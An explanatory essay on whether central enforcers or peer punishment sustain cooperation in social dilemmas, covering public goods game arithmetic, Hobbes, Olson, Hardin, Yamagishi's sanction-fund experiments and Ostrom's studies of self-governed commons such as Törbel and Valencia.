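# Punishment and Leviathan in social dilemmas: can a central enforcer sustain cooperation where individuals cannot?

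## Social dilemmas and the case for coercion, from Hobbes to Hardin

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. A fisher who takes more than the agreed catch keeps all the extra fish and bears only a small part of the damage to the stock. If every fisher does this, the stock collapses and they all end up poorer. Paying taxes, joining a strike and cutting pollution have the same structure.

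One old remedy is to punish people who hold back, so that they do better by contributing. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the most famous case for it in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that people keep their agreements only under an authority strong enough to frighten all of them. He named that authority after the sea monster in the Book of Job. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have since tested the idea on students in laboratories, on villages that share water or forest, and lately on AI agents. They disagree about whether a group needs a central enforcer, a single person or body with the sole power to punish, or whether its members can punish one another. They also ask who pays for the punishment and what stops an enforcer from abusing its power.

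### The public goods game

Most of the experiments use some version of the public goods game. Each member of a group receives an endowment of tokens, worth real money, and decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a fixed number and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. The multiplier divided by the number of members is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: what a contributor gets back personally from each token contributed. A player therefore earns:

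earnings = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × total contributions

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a common pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so that the MPCR is 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider, who shares in the common benefit without contributing to it, does best when the other three contribute everything. The free rider then keeps 20 tokens and receives 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while each contributor ends up with 24.

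| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | none present | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | none present | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches from contributing to free riding gains 12 tokens whatever the others do. Earnings rise from 32 to 44 if the rest contribute, and from 8 to 20 if none of them does. Each withheld token earns its owner an extra 0.6 and reduces the combined earnings of the other three by 1.2. The dilemma exists only while the marginal per capita return (MPCR) lies between 1/n and 1 in a group of n members, or between 0.25 and 1 in this group of four. A selfish player would contribute anyway if the MPCR were above 1, and the group would lose by contributing if it were below 0.25.

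A purely selfish player gives nothing, but most real players give something. Over several rounds of the same game, contributions usually fall, partly because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so and cut back when they see others giving less.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose now that someone can fine free riders. A selfish player who withholds a token gains 1 − MPCR. If the chance of detection is *p* and the fine for each withheld token is *f*, the player expects to lose *p* × *f*. The threat deters when

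*p* × *f* > 1 − MPCR

With an MPCR of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.6. An enforcer who catches every offender needs a fine of just over 0.6 tokens for each token withheld, and one who catches a quarter of them needs a fine of more than 2.4. The condition applies to a player who cares only about expected earnings, whatever the other players do.

At a detection rate of 25%, deterring a player from withholding all 20 tokens requires a fine of more than 48, but a free rider can earn at most 44. An enforcer who can take no more than an offender has must therefore detect free riding more often. Confiscating all 44 tokens deters a lone free rider once the chance of detection passes 12/44, or about 27%. Confiscation is least effective where cooperation has already broken down, because a free rider has only 20 tokens to lose when nobody else contributes, and the necessary detection rate rises to 60%.

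The arithmetic of a fine is the same whoever imposes it, but the politics and costs differ. In peer punishment, group members pay to reduce other members' earnings. In third-party punishment, the punisher is someone who was not harmed by the offence and holds no office. In central punishment, only one person or body may punish. Full cooperation in the four-player game is worth 48 tokens a round to the group, so each arrangement is worthwhile only if monitoring and punishment cost less than that.

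### Hobbes: covenants and the sword

Hobbes argued that people are equal enough that nobody is safe, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to come and seize the crop, and because the planter cannot know who will come, the most reasonable protection is to strike first, which Hobbes called "anticipation". He traced quarrels to competition, glory (the concern for reputation) and "diffidence", his word for distrust. The outcome is a war of every man against every man, by which he meant a lasting inclination to fight rather than constant fighting. While that inclination lasts, nobody has reason to farm, build or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

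Everyone would gain from a peace agreement, but anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes derived the rule that a person should give up the right to everything when others are equally willing. The same problem affects any bargain in which one side performs first, because that side "has no assurance the other will perform after". Pride in keeping one's word might hold people to a bargain, but Hobbes thought it too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth or command. He therefore relied on fear, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

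Hobbes also rejected the possibility that people could manage without a sovereign, whether in small groups or large ones. A small group gives no security, he argued, because a few extra men on the other side can decide the fight. A large group whose members each follow their own judgement will quarrel about how to use its strength. Bees and ants live together without government, but among them, he wrote, the common good does not differ from the private. In modern terms, they face no social dilemma, whereas people do and so need a common power. People create that power by agreeing with one another to give up their right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The sovereign can then use their combined strength to frighten each of them.

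Michael Moehler (2009) points out in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that the social contract binds the citizens to one another, while the sovereign receives power as a free gift and promises nothing in return. Hobbes thus solved the problem of enforcing agreements among subjects by creating a sovereign who is not bound by any agreement.

Hobbes also had a version of the deterrence condition. If the harm inflicted is smaller than the benefit of the crime, he called it the price of the crime rather than a punishment. In the four-player game, a fine of half a token for each token withheld, imposed without fail, would be a price in this sense, because a selfish player would still gain by withholding.

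### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Hobbes wrote three centuries before game theory, and his modern readers disagree about which game he described. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting (not cooperating) is the better choice whatever the other player does. The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, if they care only about their own tokens. In an assurance game, each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

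In Moehler's example of an assurance game, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 3. Let *p* be the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating. The expected payoff is then 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 3*p* from defecting. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate will also cooperate. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 3 to 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting then gives the higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (6 rather than 4) or defects (0 rather than −2), so trusting the other player no longer makes cooperation the better choice.

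John Rawls and David Gauthier read Hobbes as describing a prisoner's dilemma played once. Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, likewise holds that Hobbes in effect treats only the one-shot game. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) sets out the objections to this reading. Hobbes wrote of people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", and such people prefer peace to conquest. Defection in a prisoner's dilemma also does not depend on fear, because a player defects even when certain of the other's good will. The reading still fails if the game is repeated. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore no reason to cooperate in any earlier round. If the game has no known end, almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable, including peace, so an absolute sovereign is no longer necessary.

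Moehler's alternative rests on a distinction between Hobbes's second and third laws of nature. The second requires people to lay down their right to everything if others will too, and the third requires them to keep their covenants. According to Moehler, people in the state of nature face only the assurance problem behind the second law. Compliance becomes a problem later, once society exists and Hobbes's character the Foole asks why he should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him.

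The choice of game affects how people could set up a sovereign, because no one can yet enforce the founding covenant. If each person always did better by defecting, people would defect on that covenant too, and only conquest, which Hobbes allowed as a second route to sovereignty, could produce a Leviathan. In an assurance game, they can found one by agreement, provided that each trusts the rest to join.

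Punishment also plays a different role in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer must threaten each person individually with a penalty large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition. This is the direct effect of punishment. In an assurance game, most people would cooperate if they were sure others would, so they need to know that others can be punished too. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi later based their reading of Hobbes on this indirect effect.

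Punishment can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game above. Moehler's Foole expects 6 from free riding undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches him and takes his life. If the chance of detection is 3/8, free riding is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 he gets from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, any chance above 1/4 would be enough. Cooperation is then the best choice only if others cooperate, so people still need to trust each other to do so.

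Hobbes's text fits the assurance reading better where ordinary people are concerned, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect whatever others did, which would make the condition "when others are so too" pointless. But the assurance reading does not establish Hobbes's conclusion that peace requires a sovereign. Schaefer and Sohn object that peace is a stable outcome of an assurance game, and that people who can talk to each other or move in turn should often reach it. A game with only peaceable players also leaves out the people Hobbes described as enjoying conquest for its own sake.

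Later models therefore mix different types of player and make each player unsure whom he is facing. Hun Chung showed that war is the only equilibrium if there are enough aggressive people, or if everyone values survival highly enough. In simulations by Peter Vanderschraaf, players learn from experience, and even a tiny share of aggressors drives peaceable players towards attacking first. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, players care to varying degrees about how much they have compared with others, and none knows how much the others care. Distrust alone then unravels cooperation, even with no aggressors present. Whichever model is closest to Hobbes, they all show that a few bad actors, or the mere suspicion of them, can wreck cooperation among people who would prefer it.

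### Olson: why large groups need selective incentives

Taylor finds earlier versions of Hobbes's argument in Chinese works of the fourth and third centuries BC, the *Book of Lord Shang* and the writings of Han Fei Tzu. Hobbes had no account of group size. David Hume supplied part of one in the eighteenth century when he observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

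In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) turned this observation into a general theory. He argued that self-interested people will not act on a common interest, except in small groups. Social scientists of the time commonly assumed that they would, just as individuals act on their own interests. The benefit that a union, a lobby or a state wins for its members is a public good, meaning that if anyone in the group has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others, so a member who pays nothing enjoys it too. Olson's opening example is an industry of many small firms. All want a higher price, but each gains by producing more, which drives the price down. For the same reason, no single firm will pay for a lobby to obtain a tariff that would benefit them all.

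Olson thought a member who stopped paying would lead others to stop only if they noticed. In a large organisation, the loss of one subscription does not visibly raise anyone else's burden, so nobody reacts, and a sensible member need not keep paying for fear that the organisation will fail if he stops. Olson offered the state as the hardest test of his argument. A state can call on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and it provides the law and order on which all business depends, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

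The public goods game shows why group size matters. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 while the group grows from four to a hundred, the MPCR drops from 0.4 to 0.016, and the gain from withholding a token rises from 0.6 to 0.984. Olson added that in a large group no handful of members gains enough to pay for the good on everyone's behalf, and that the cost of organising rises with numbers. Small groups, he argued, often provide some of the good but usually too little, and the member with the largest stake tends to bear more than a fair share of the cost.

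In Olson's view, a large group acts only under "selective incentives", which treat those who contribute differently from those who do not. These may be rewards or punishments, but they must be worth more to the member than his share of the cost. This is the deterrence condition for a very large group in which every offender is caught. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name overstates his argument, given what he conceded about small groups, and contributions in public goods games are not literally zero. The theory also does not explain who would pay for the selective incentives. A group whose members will not pay for the common good may not pay for punishment either, a problem that Yamagishi studied in the laboratory in the 1980s as second-order free riding.

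### Hardin: mutual coercion

Three years after Olson's book, the biologist Garrett Hardin published *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) in *Science*. His main subject was population growth, but readers mostly remember his example of herdsmen grazing cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which everyone shares. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

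Hardin dismissed appeals to conscience because they work only on people who have one, and those who restrain themselves lose ground to those who do not. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. He gave the example of taxes, which nobody enjoys, but which people accept as compulsory because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Coercion in this sense need not mean prohibition. A city that charges for parking and fines overstayers still lets drivers stay if they pay.

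Hardin's formula is milder than Hobbes's, because his citizens agree on particular restraints and need not permanently surrender their judgement to a ruler. It also fits the assurance game well, since people who would hold back if others did have good reason to vote for a rule that binds everybody. Hardin gave little attention to whether the herdsmen might draw up and police such rules themselves, as Ostrom later found many communities doing. He expected officials to enforce the rules, but he quoted the Roman question of who shall watch the watchers, and he thought the great challenge was to invent the feedback needed to keep officials honest.

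## Yamagishi's sanction fund and the problem of who pays, 1986 to 1988

Police, courts and inspectors cost money, and the order they keep benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Enforcement is therefore also a public good, and a selfish person has the same reason to let others pay for it as to let them provide the original good. Even Hobbes's sovereign needs money and men, which somebody must supply first. In the 1980s Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, studied this problem in the laboratory by letting group members decide how much to pay for punishment.

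### Enforcement as a public good

Suppose the players in the four-player game can set up a fund that secures full contribution if each pays 2 tokens. Everyone then nets 30 instead of 20. But a member who contributes to the pot but not to the fund nets 32, as long as the fund still works without those 2 tokens. Social scientists call it second-order free riding when someone contributes to the common good but leaves others to pay for punishment. If all four do this, there is no fund, and selfish players go back to contributing nothing.

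Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer used this point in 1970 to dismiss Olson's selective incentives. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, agreed that anyone who uses an incentive provides a public good and so invites free riding. But she argued that someone who would not contribute to the common good may still pay for incentives, because the two decisions have different costs and returns. A token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to its owner, while a token spent on a threat pays for itself if it brings in more than 2.5 extra tokens from other people, and a good threat may bring in far more.

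In the four-player game, a member who alone paid the fund's whole cost of 8 tokens would net 24, more than the 20 earned without cooperation. Each member would prefer that someone else paid, but a selfish member who was sure that nobody else would pay should pay the full cost. Paying alone stops being worthwhile as the group grows. With a hundred members and the same multiplier, a fund at 2 tokens a head costs 200, while full cooperation still raises each member's earnings by only 12.

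Oliver also explained why groups that want everyone to cooperate tend to rely on threats. Rewards cost more as more people cooperate. In the four-player game, each reward would have to exceed the 12 tokens that a free rider gains, so rewarding all four players would cost more than 48 tokens a round, which is what full cooperation is worth to the group. If everyone complies with a threat of punishment, nobody has to carry it out. Some groups add a further layer of incentives to get the enforcers to act, which someone also has to pay for. Oliver's example is the workplace charity campaign, whose organisers give business leaders lunches and public thanks for pressing their employees to donate.

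### Why people who distrust others might pay

Psychologists approached the problem through trust. In 1977, Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel reviewed twenty years of experimental games and proposed goal/expectation theory, which holds that players cooperate when they both want mutual cooperation and expect the other side to cooperate. A player who wants mutual cooperation but doesn't expect it holds back for fear of exploitation.

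Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, cite many experiments in which people who expected more cooperation also cooperated more. In one condition of their own study, players guessed afterwards that the other two members had given 329 yen on average. The others had given about 240, and the guess was much closer to the 346 yen that the players themselves had given. People may judge others by their own conduct, in which case part of the correlation exists because cooperating leads people to expect cooperation.

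Goal/expectation theory suits pairs better than groups. In a pair, a player who answers defection with defection hurts only the defector. In a larger group, withholding a contribution in protest also hurts the members who cooperated. Van Lange, Rockenbach and Yamagishi (2014), in *Reward and Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, recall that Yamagishi started from this difference in 1986. His "structural" version of the theory holds that people who want mutual cooperation, but do not believe they can get it by setting an example, will support a change in the rules, such as a system that punishes free riders. Under such a system, even someone with little faith in human nature can expect others to contribute for fear of a fine.

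Paying into a sanction fund may require less trust than contributing to the pot, because it puts less at risk. A member who is alone in contributing 20 tokens to the pot loses 12, whereas a member who pays 2 tokens into a fund that then fails loses only 2. Suppose that each member can pay 2 tokens, that the fund needs all four payments to work, and that nobody contributes to the pot without it. Let *q* be the probability that the other three pay. A member who pays can then expect 30*q* + 18(1 − *q*) tokens, and one who refuses keeps 20. Paying is the better choice once *q* exceeds 1/6, so a person far too suspicious to contribute without the fund might still pay into it.

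With these numbers, the decision about the fund is an assurance game. In a research project of 1991 and 1992, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka argued that a wide range of remedies for social dilemmas work by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and that this offers a way out of the second-order problem. They interpreted Pruitt and Kimmel's theory as describing the same change in a player's mind. But the way out works only if every payment is needed. If three payments are enough, the fourth member again earns 32 by refusing and 30 by paying.

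### The 1986 experiment

Yamagishi tested his theory on 48 groups of four. Members decided how much of their endowment to contribute to a public good, and in some groups they could also pay into a "punishment fund". The fund took money from whichever member had contributed least. In the weak version that member lost as much as the group had paid in, and in the strong version twice as much. Later researchers call this kind of arrangement pool punishment. Van Lange and colleagues give the average contributions:

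| Sanctioning system | Loss to the lowest contributor | Share of endowment contributed |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 44% |
| Weak | the amount in the fund | 52% |
| Strong | twice the amount in the fund | 74% |

The strong fund raised contributions by 30 percentage points and the weak one by only 8. The deterrence condition may explain part of the difference. If each member of the four-player game pays 2 tokens into such a fund, the fine is 8 tokens in the weak version and 16 in the strong. A player who withholds everything gains 12 tokens, so only the strong fine makes free riding unprofitable.

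*Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues, 2011) compares fining only the lowest contributor with fining everyone who falls short of a required contribution. Its example of the first rule is a police officer who sees several cars speeding and can stop only the fastest. In the model, a fine of *P* can enforce a requirement of up to *P*/(1 − MPCR) tokens under either rule. A fine of 8 can therefore enforce a requirement of 13 tokens in the four-player game, but not 20.

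If the group demands all 20 anyway and fines every offender 8 tokens, selfish players give nothing, since the fine costs them less than compliance. If it fines only the lowest contributor, each player has a reason to give slightly more than the next. Under Kamijo and colleagues' formula, players then choose at random between 0 and 13 tokens, with an average of about 9.6. Their experiment supported the direction of this prediction, as groups whose fine was too small for the requirement contributed more when only the lowest contributor was punished. A weak fund of Yamagishi's type can thus have some effect on selfish players even when it does not fully deter them.

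Yamagishi had also measured his participants' general trust in other people. Low trusters increased their contributions over time with the strong fund, but not with the weak fund or with none. This pattern supports the structural theory, which implies that people who hold back out of fear will contribute once they have good protection. It does not show whether low trusters came to expect more of the others or simply feared the fine themselves, because every member of a group faced the same threat. Two decades later, Shinada and Yamagishi designed experiments to separate the two effects.

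Participants paid little into the fund, and Van Lange and colleagues conclude that the mere threat of punishment was enough to sustain cooperation. The design made small payments more effective because the fund combined four members' payments, doubled the total in the strong version and deducted it from one person. Larger payments could reduce net welfare, the group's total earnings after the costs of punishing and being punished, even if cooperation rose. In the four-player game, a rise in contributions from 44% to 74% is worth 14.4 tokens to the group. If members pay a total of *x* tokens into the strong fund and the lowest contributor loses 2*x*, punishment costs the group 3*x*. The group therefore comes out ahead only if *x* is less than 4.8, or 1.2 tokens per member. For the weak fund, which raised contributions less, the limit is just under half a token per member.

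### Serious dilemmas and the comparison with the United States

In one of two further studies that Yamagishi published in 1988, participants were more willing to pay for punishment when the dilemma was more serious. Van Lange and colleagues discuss this result alongside experiments in which groups turned to a leader, or divided a shared resource into private portions, after many members had failed to cooperate. People seem more willing to pay for an authority when they can see that goodwill has not worked. This is implied by the structural theory, according to which people want to change the rules because voluntary cooperation has failed.

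For the other study, Yamagishi repeated the 1986 experiment with North Americans, again in 48 single-sex groups of four. The main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. This contradicts the common belief that Japan is the more cooperative society, which Yamagishi, in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, traces to its reputation for group harmony. Yamagishi had also predicted from the structural theory that the less trusting Japanese would pay more into the punishment fund, but this difference did not appear. The results therefore supported the theory's prediction about how people behave under a sanctioning system, but not its prediction about who will pay for one, which is the part that bears on the second-order problem.

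Later evidence complicates the role of trust further. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 experiments with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more in high-trust societies. This fits better with the idea that punishment works only where people count on one another to use it against free riders than with the idea that it achieves most in low-trust societies because people there contribute only under pressure.

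But all these experiments used peer punishment, in which members choose their own targets, and in some societies members punished people who had contributed more than they had. Yamagishi's participants could not do this, because they decided only how much to pay into the fund, and a fixed rule determined who lost money. Balliet and Van Lange's result therefore counts against any general claim that punishment works best where trust is lowest, but a fund with a fixed rule might still work in a distrustful society.

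### Is punishment cheap enough to pay for itself?

Another response to the second-order problem is that it is smaller than the first. A player gains 12 tokens by withholding everything from the pot but only 2 by skipping the fund, so the group could deter skipping with a fine of just over 2 tokens. If each further level of enforcement costs a sixth as much as the one below, as the fund does here, enforcing payment into the fund costs each member a third of a token, and the level above that costs about a twentieth of a token.

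Shinada and Yamagishi trace this argument to several evolutionary models, including those by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) and by Joseph Henrich and Boyd (2001). In Boyd and Richerson's model, punishers punish both free riders and anyone who fails to punish. Henrich and Boyd added a weak tendency to copy the majority. At a high enough level of punishing non-punishers, the advantage of not punishing becomes so small that this tendency outweighs it. People then punish at that level, which makes punishment worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to the original decision to contribute.

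Shinada and Yamagishi's second experiment gives some support to the premise that punishing is cheap. Players could pay to reduce another member's earnings, and they spent an average of 23 yen on this, compared with 414 yen on contributions to the common good. But the average was low partly because only 12 of the 46 players punished at all. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) found in a theoretical analysis that cooperation in punishing is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original dilemma. It also found that hypocrisy can help start collective action. In the four-player game, a hypocrite can profit. A member who finances the whole fund for 8 tokens, makes the other three contribute and escapes the fine for keeping back 20 tokens nets 36. Under Yamagishi's rule, this member would not have escaped the fine, because they would have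 been the lowest contributor.

The weakness of the cost-reduction argument is that punishers still bear a small cost. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) argued that people who contribute but leave punishment to others should therefore do better than those who punish, so natural selection should favour them. Adding levels of punishment shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it. If players are purely selfish, they won't punish at the last level, because nobody punishes those who shirk there. Enforcement then fails at each level below. Henrich and Boyd's model avoids this only because its players are also conformists.

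Anger could also be the missing motive. According to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people cheated by a free rider retaliate without weighing whether it is worth it to them personally. If free riders expect this, contributing becomes their better choice. But anger explains retaliation against a known cheat more easily than regular payments into a fund, which members must make before anyone has offended. The fund also lacks one of the savings Oliver identified, because members pay even when everyone complies.

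Even where conformity or anger closes the gap, the group may not benefit. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* shows that people can keep almost any rule in force, including one that leaves everybody worse off, if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish.

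## Communities that enforce their own rules, from 1990

A group needs no sanction fund if a free rider expects the others to stop cooperating in return. People who deal with one another repeatedly can make that threat without a sovereign. From the late 1980s, political scientists, lawyers and economic historians used this idea to explain how villagers, ranchers and merchants kept order among themselves. Many of the communities they studied also had guards, fines and courts.

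### Repetition in place of a sovereign

Suppose the players in the four-player game meet round after round. All of them contribute until someone holds back, and after that nobody contributes again. A member who goes on contributing earns 32 tokens a round. One who withholds everything earns 44 tokens once and 20 in every later round. Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik, in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, write the value of a choice in a repeated game as

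(1 − δ) × earnings now + δ × earnings later

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. Holding back is worth 44(1 − δ) + 20δ, and contributing is worth 32. Even a selfish player therefore does at least as well by contributing if

δ ≥ (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5

With ten players and the same multiplier, a lone free rider earns 48.8 tokens, and the threshold rises to 16.8/28.8, or about 0.58. The threshold stays below 0.625 however large the group becomes, so size alone does little harm to this kind of cooperation. Large groups struggle to cooperate mainly because their members know less about one another and come and go more often.

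If the others notice a defection only with probability *q*, and keep contributing when they miss it, the threshold for δ becomes 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.67 if they notice half of all defections and 0.8 if they notice a quarter. Turnover also raises the threshold, because a player who may soon leave has less to lose from a breakdown in cooperation. If one member in five leaves after each round, a player who would otherwise need a δ of 0.5 needs 0.625. With the same turnover, the player needs 0.83 if the others notice half of all defections, and if they notice only a quarter, no player who discounts the future at all would cooperate. These figures hold only if people who leave can start again elsewhere without their bad reputation following them.

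Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. Lehmann and colleagues argue that reciprocity can support cooperation in a society of any size, as long as people care enough about the future, know enough about what others have done, and don't know when the game will end. But they predict that growing societies will need more nested groups, local enforcement, central coercive power and formal rules to keep reciprocity working. On this view, a state is one of the ways large societies sustain reciprocity.

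The threat to stop contributing forever also hurts the members who cooperated, which was Yamagishi's reason for turning to sanction funds, and a single mistake sets it off. If each of four players accidentally fails to contribute in one round out of a hundred, cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average. With a thousand players, it would almost certainly collapse in the first round. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, wrote that such models did not describe any community she had studied. People in those communities broke the rules fairly often, yet the rules survived for centuries.

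### Törbel's cows and Valencia's canals

Ostrom studied common-pool resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is lost to the rest. Hardin's shared pasture is one such resource. Ostrom's cases included farmers who faced the same temptation as his herdsmen but had found ways to restrain themselves.

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their fields privately but share the summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation channels. In 1483 the residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded this quota, and he kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide, because the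 villagers had to count each family's cows at the start of the summer to work out its share of the cheese. Citizens voted on the statutes. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture.

Farmers near Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, had more reason to cheat, since stolen water could save a season's crop. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals met to approve written rules. When water is low, the farms along a canal take it in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as he needs on his turn without wasting any, but if he isn't ready he must wait for the next rotation. The farmers of each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who appoints guards to patrol it. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside the cathedral. They judge disputes immediately and in public, without lawyers,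 and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

Two books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally. Recorded thefts numbered about 200, or 0.8% of those 25,000 opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers stole only about 3% of the times they could have.

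These communities had enforcers, although they are often called decentralised. Törbel had an official who levied fines, and Valencia had paid guards, elected officers and a court. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, who owes his subjects nothing, these enforcers answered to the community. A syndic in Valencia, for example, could lose his post for handling the water unfairly.

The fines were too small to explain why people obeyed. If guards caught one theft in four, a fine would have to exceed four times the value of the stolen water to meet the deterrence condition, but the usual fine in Castellón was a few pennies at most. Ostrom explained the high compliance with an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi had developed for taxpayers, called "quasi-voluntary compliance". Levi argued that most people pay willingly if they believe that the money serves its purpose and that others pay too, and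 that coercion matters because it supports the second belief. Similarly, a farmer who heard that a guard had caught a thief learned that his neighbours were not getting away with theft, and could go on obeying without feeling like a fool. This is the indirect effect of punishment. The direct effect was probably larger than the fines suggest, because a farmer caught stealing also lost face in front of people he had to live with, but the fine books don't show how much each effect contributed.

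These villages also made it easier to get people to enforce the rules. When farmers took turns using the water, the next in line was already waiting by the canal and had good reason to make sure that the one before him stopped on time. Guards kept part of the fines. Ostrom added a benefit that earlier theorists had overlooked. A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether they are obeying, which he needs to know to decide whether to obey himself. In a later model of irrigation by Franz Weissing and Ostrom, theft stays limited only if monitors gain enough from catching a thief to justify the effort of monitoring. The model also has stable outcomes in which monitoring fails, so a village won't necessarily reach a good one.

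### Eight design principles

The rules differed so much between communities that Ostrom found no single rule behind their success. She instead proposed eight general design principles that the long-lived communities tended to share and the failed ones tended to lack. They concern boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, members' say in changing the rules, monitoring, graduated penalties, ways to settle disputes, freedom from state interference, and links with larger organisations.

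Graduated penalties start low and rise for people who offend seriously or repeatedly. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom included, guards on horseback dealt with minor offences by demanding cash and sake for themselves, while the worst offenders risked banishment. A guard in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles for their vegetables in a closed forest because they thought the headman had set the opening date too late. They had to donate to the village school instead of giving the usual sake. A guard who lives in the same village as the offenders can tell a desperate or reasonable offence from a selfish one, and Ostrom thought that a harsh fine for the first kind would only cause resentment.

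Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles on 91 studies and 77 individual cases published since her book. They split three of the principles in two. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present, leaving out cases where the evidence was missing or unclear.

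| Design principle | Successful cases in which it was present | Failed cases in which it was present |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
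| 4a. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties are graduated | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The state accepts the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Small organisations sit within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

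Every principle was more common among the successful communities, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the last. The two rows on monitoring are the most relevant to the debate about Leviathan. More than a third of the failed communities had monitors, but only one in nine had monitors who were accountable to the users. In one community forest in Nepal, for example, households paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not oversee them, and people had begun to take too much timber.

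The figures rest on only a few dozen published cases per principle, sometimes fewer, and the researchers who wrote up those cases judged for themselves what counted as success. The direction of cause is also uncertain. In a study of 95 Indian communities, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with a guard were in worse condition than those without, and suggested that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in poor condition. Some critics reject the emphasis on penalties. Frances Cleaver described villagers in western Zimbabwe who preferred long negotiations to fines. She reported that the village most successful at managing water was also known for its other shared activities.

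A comparison with state-run systems supports the same conclusion as the case counts. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by the national government. After Lam allowed for differences in terrain and size, the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food, even though farmers often built their canal works from mud, trees and stones while many government systems used modern engineering. Lam's result is evidence against having a distant authority run the canals itself. It is weaker evidence about an authority that only backs up local rules, which Ostrom thought could help.

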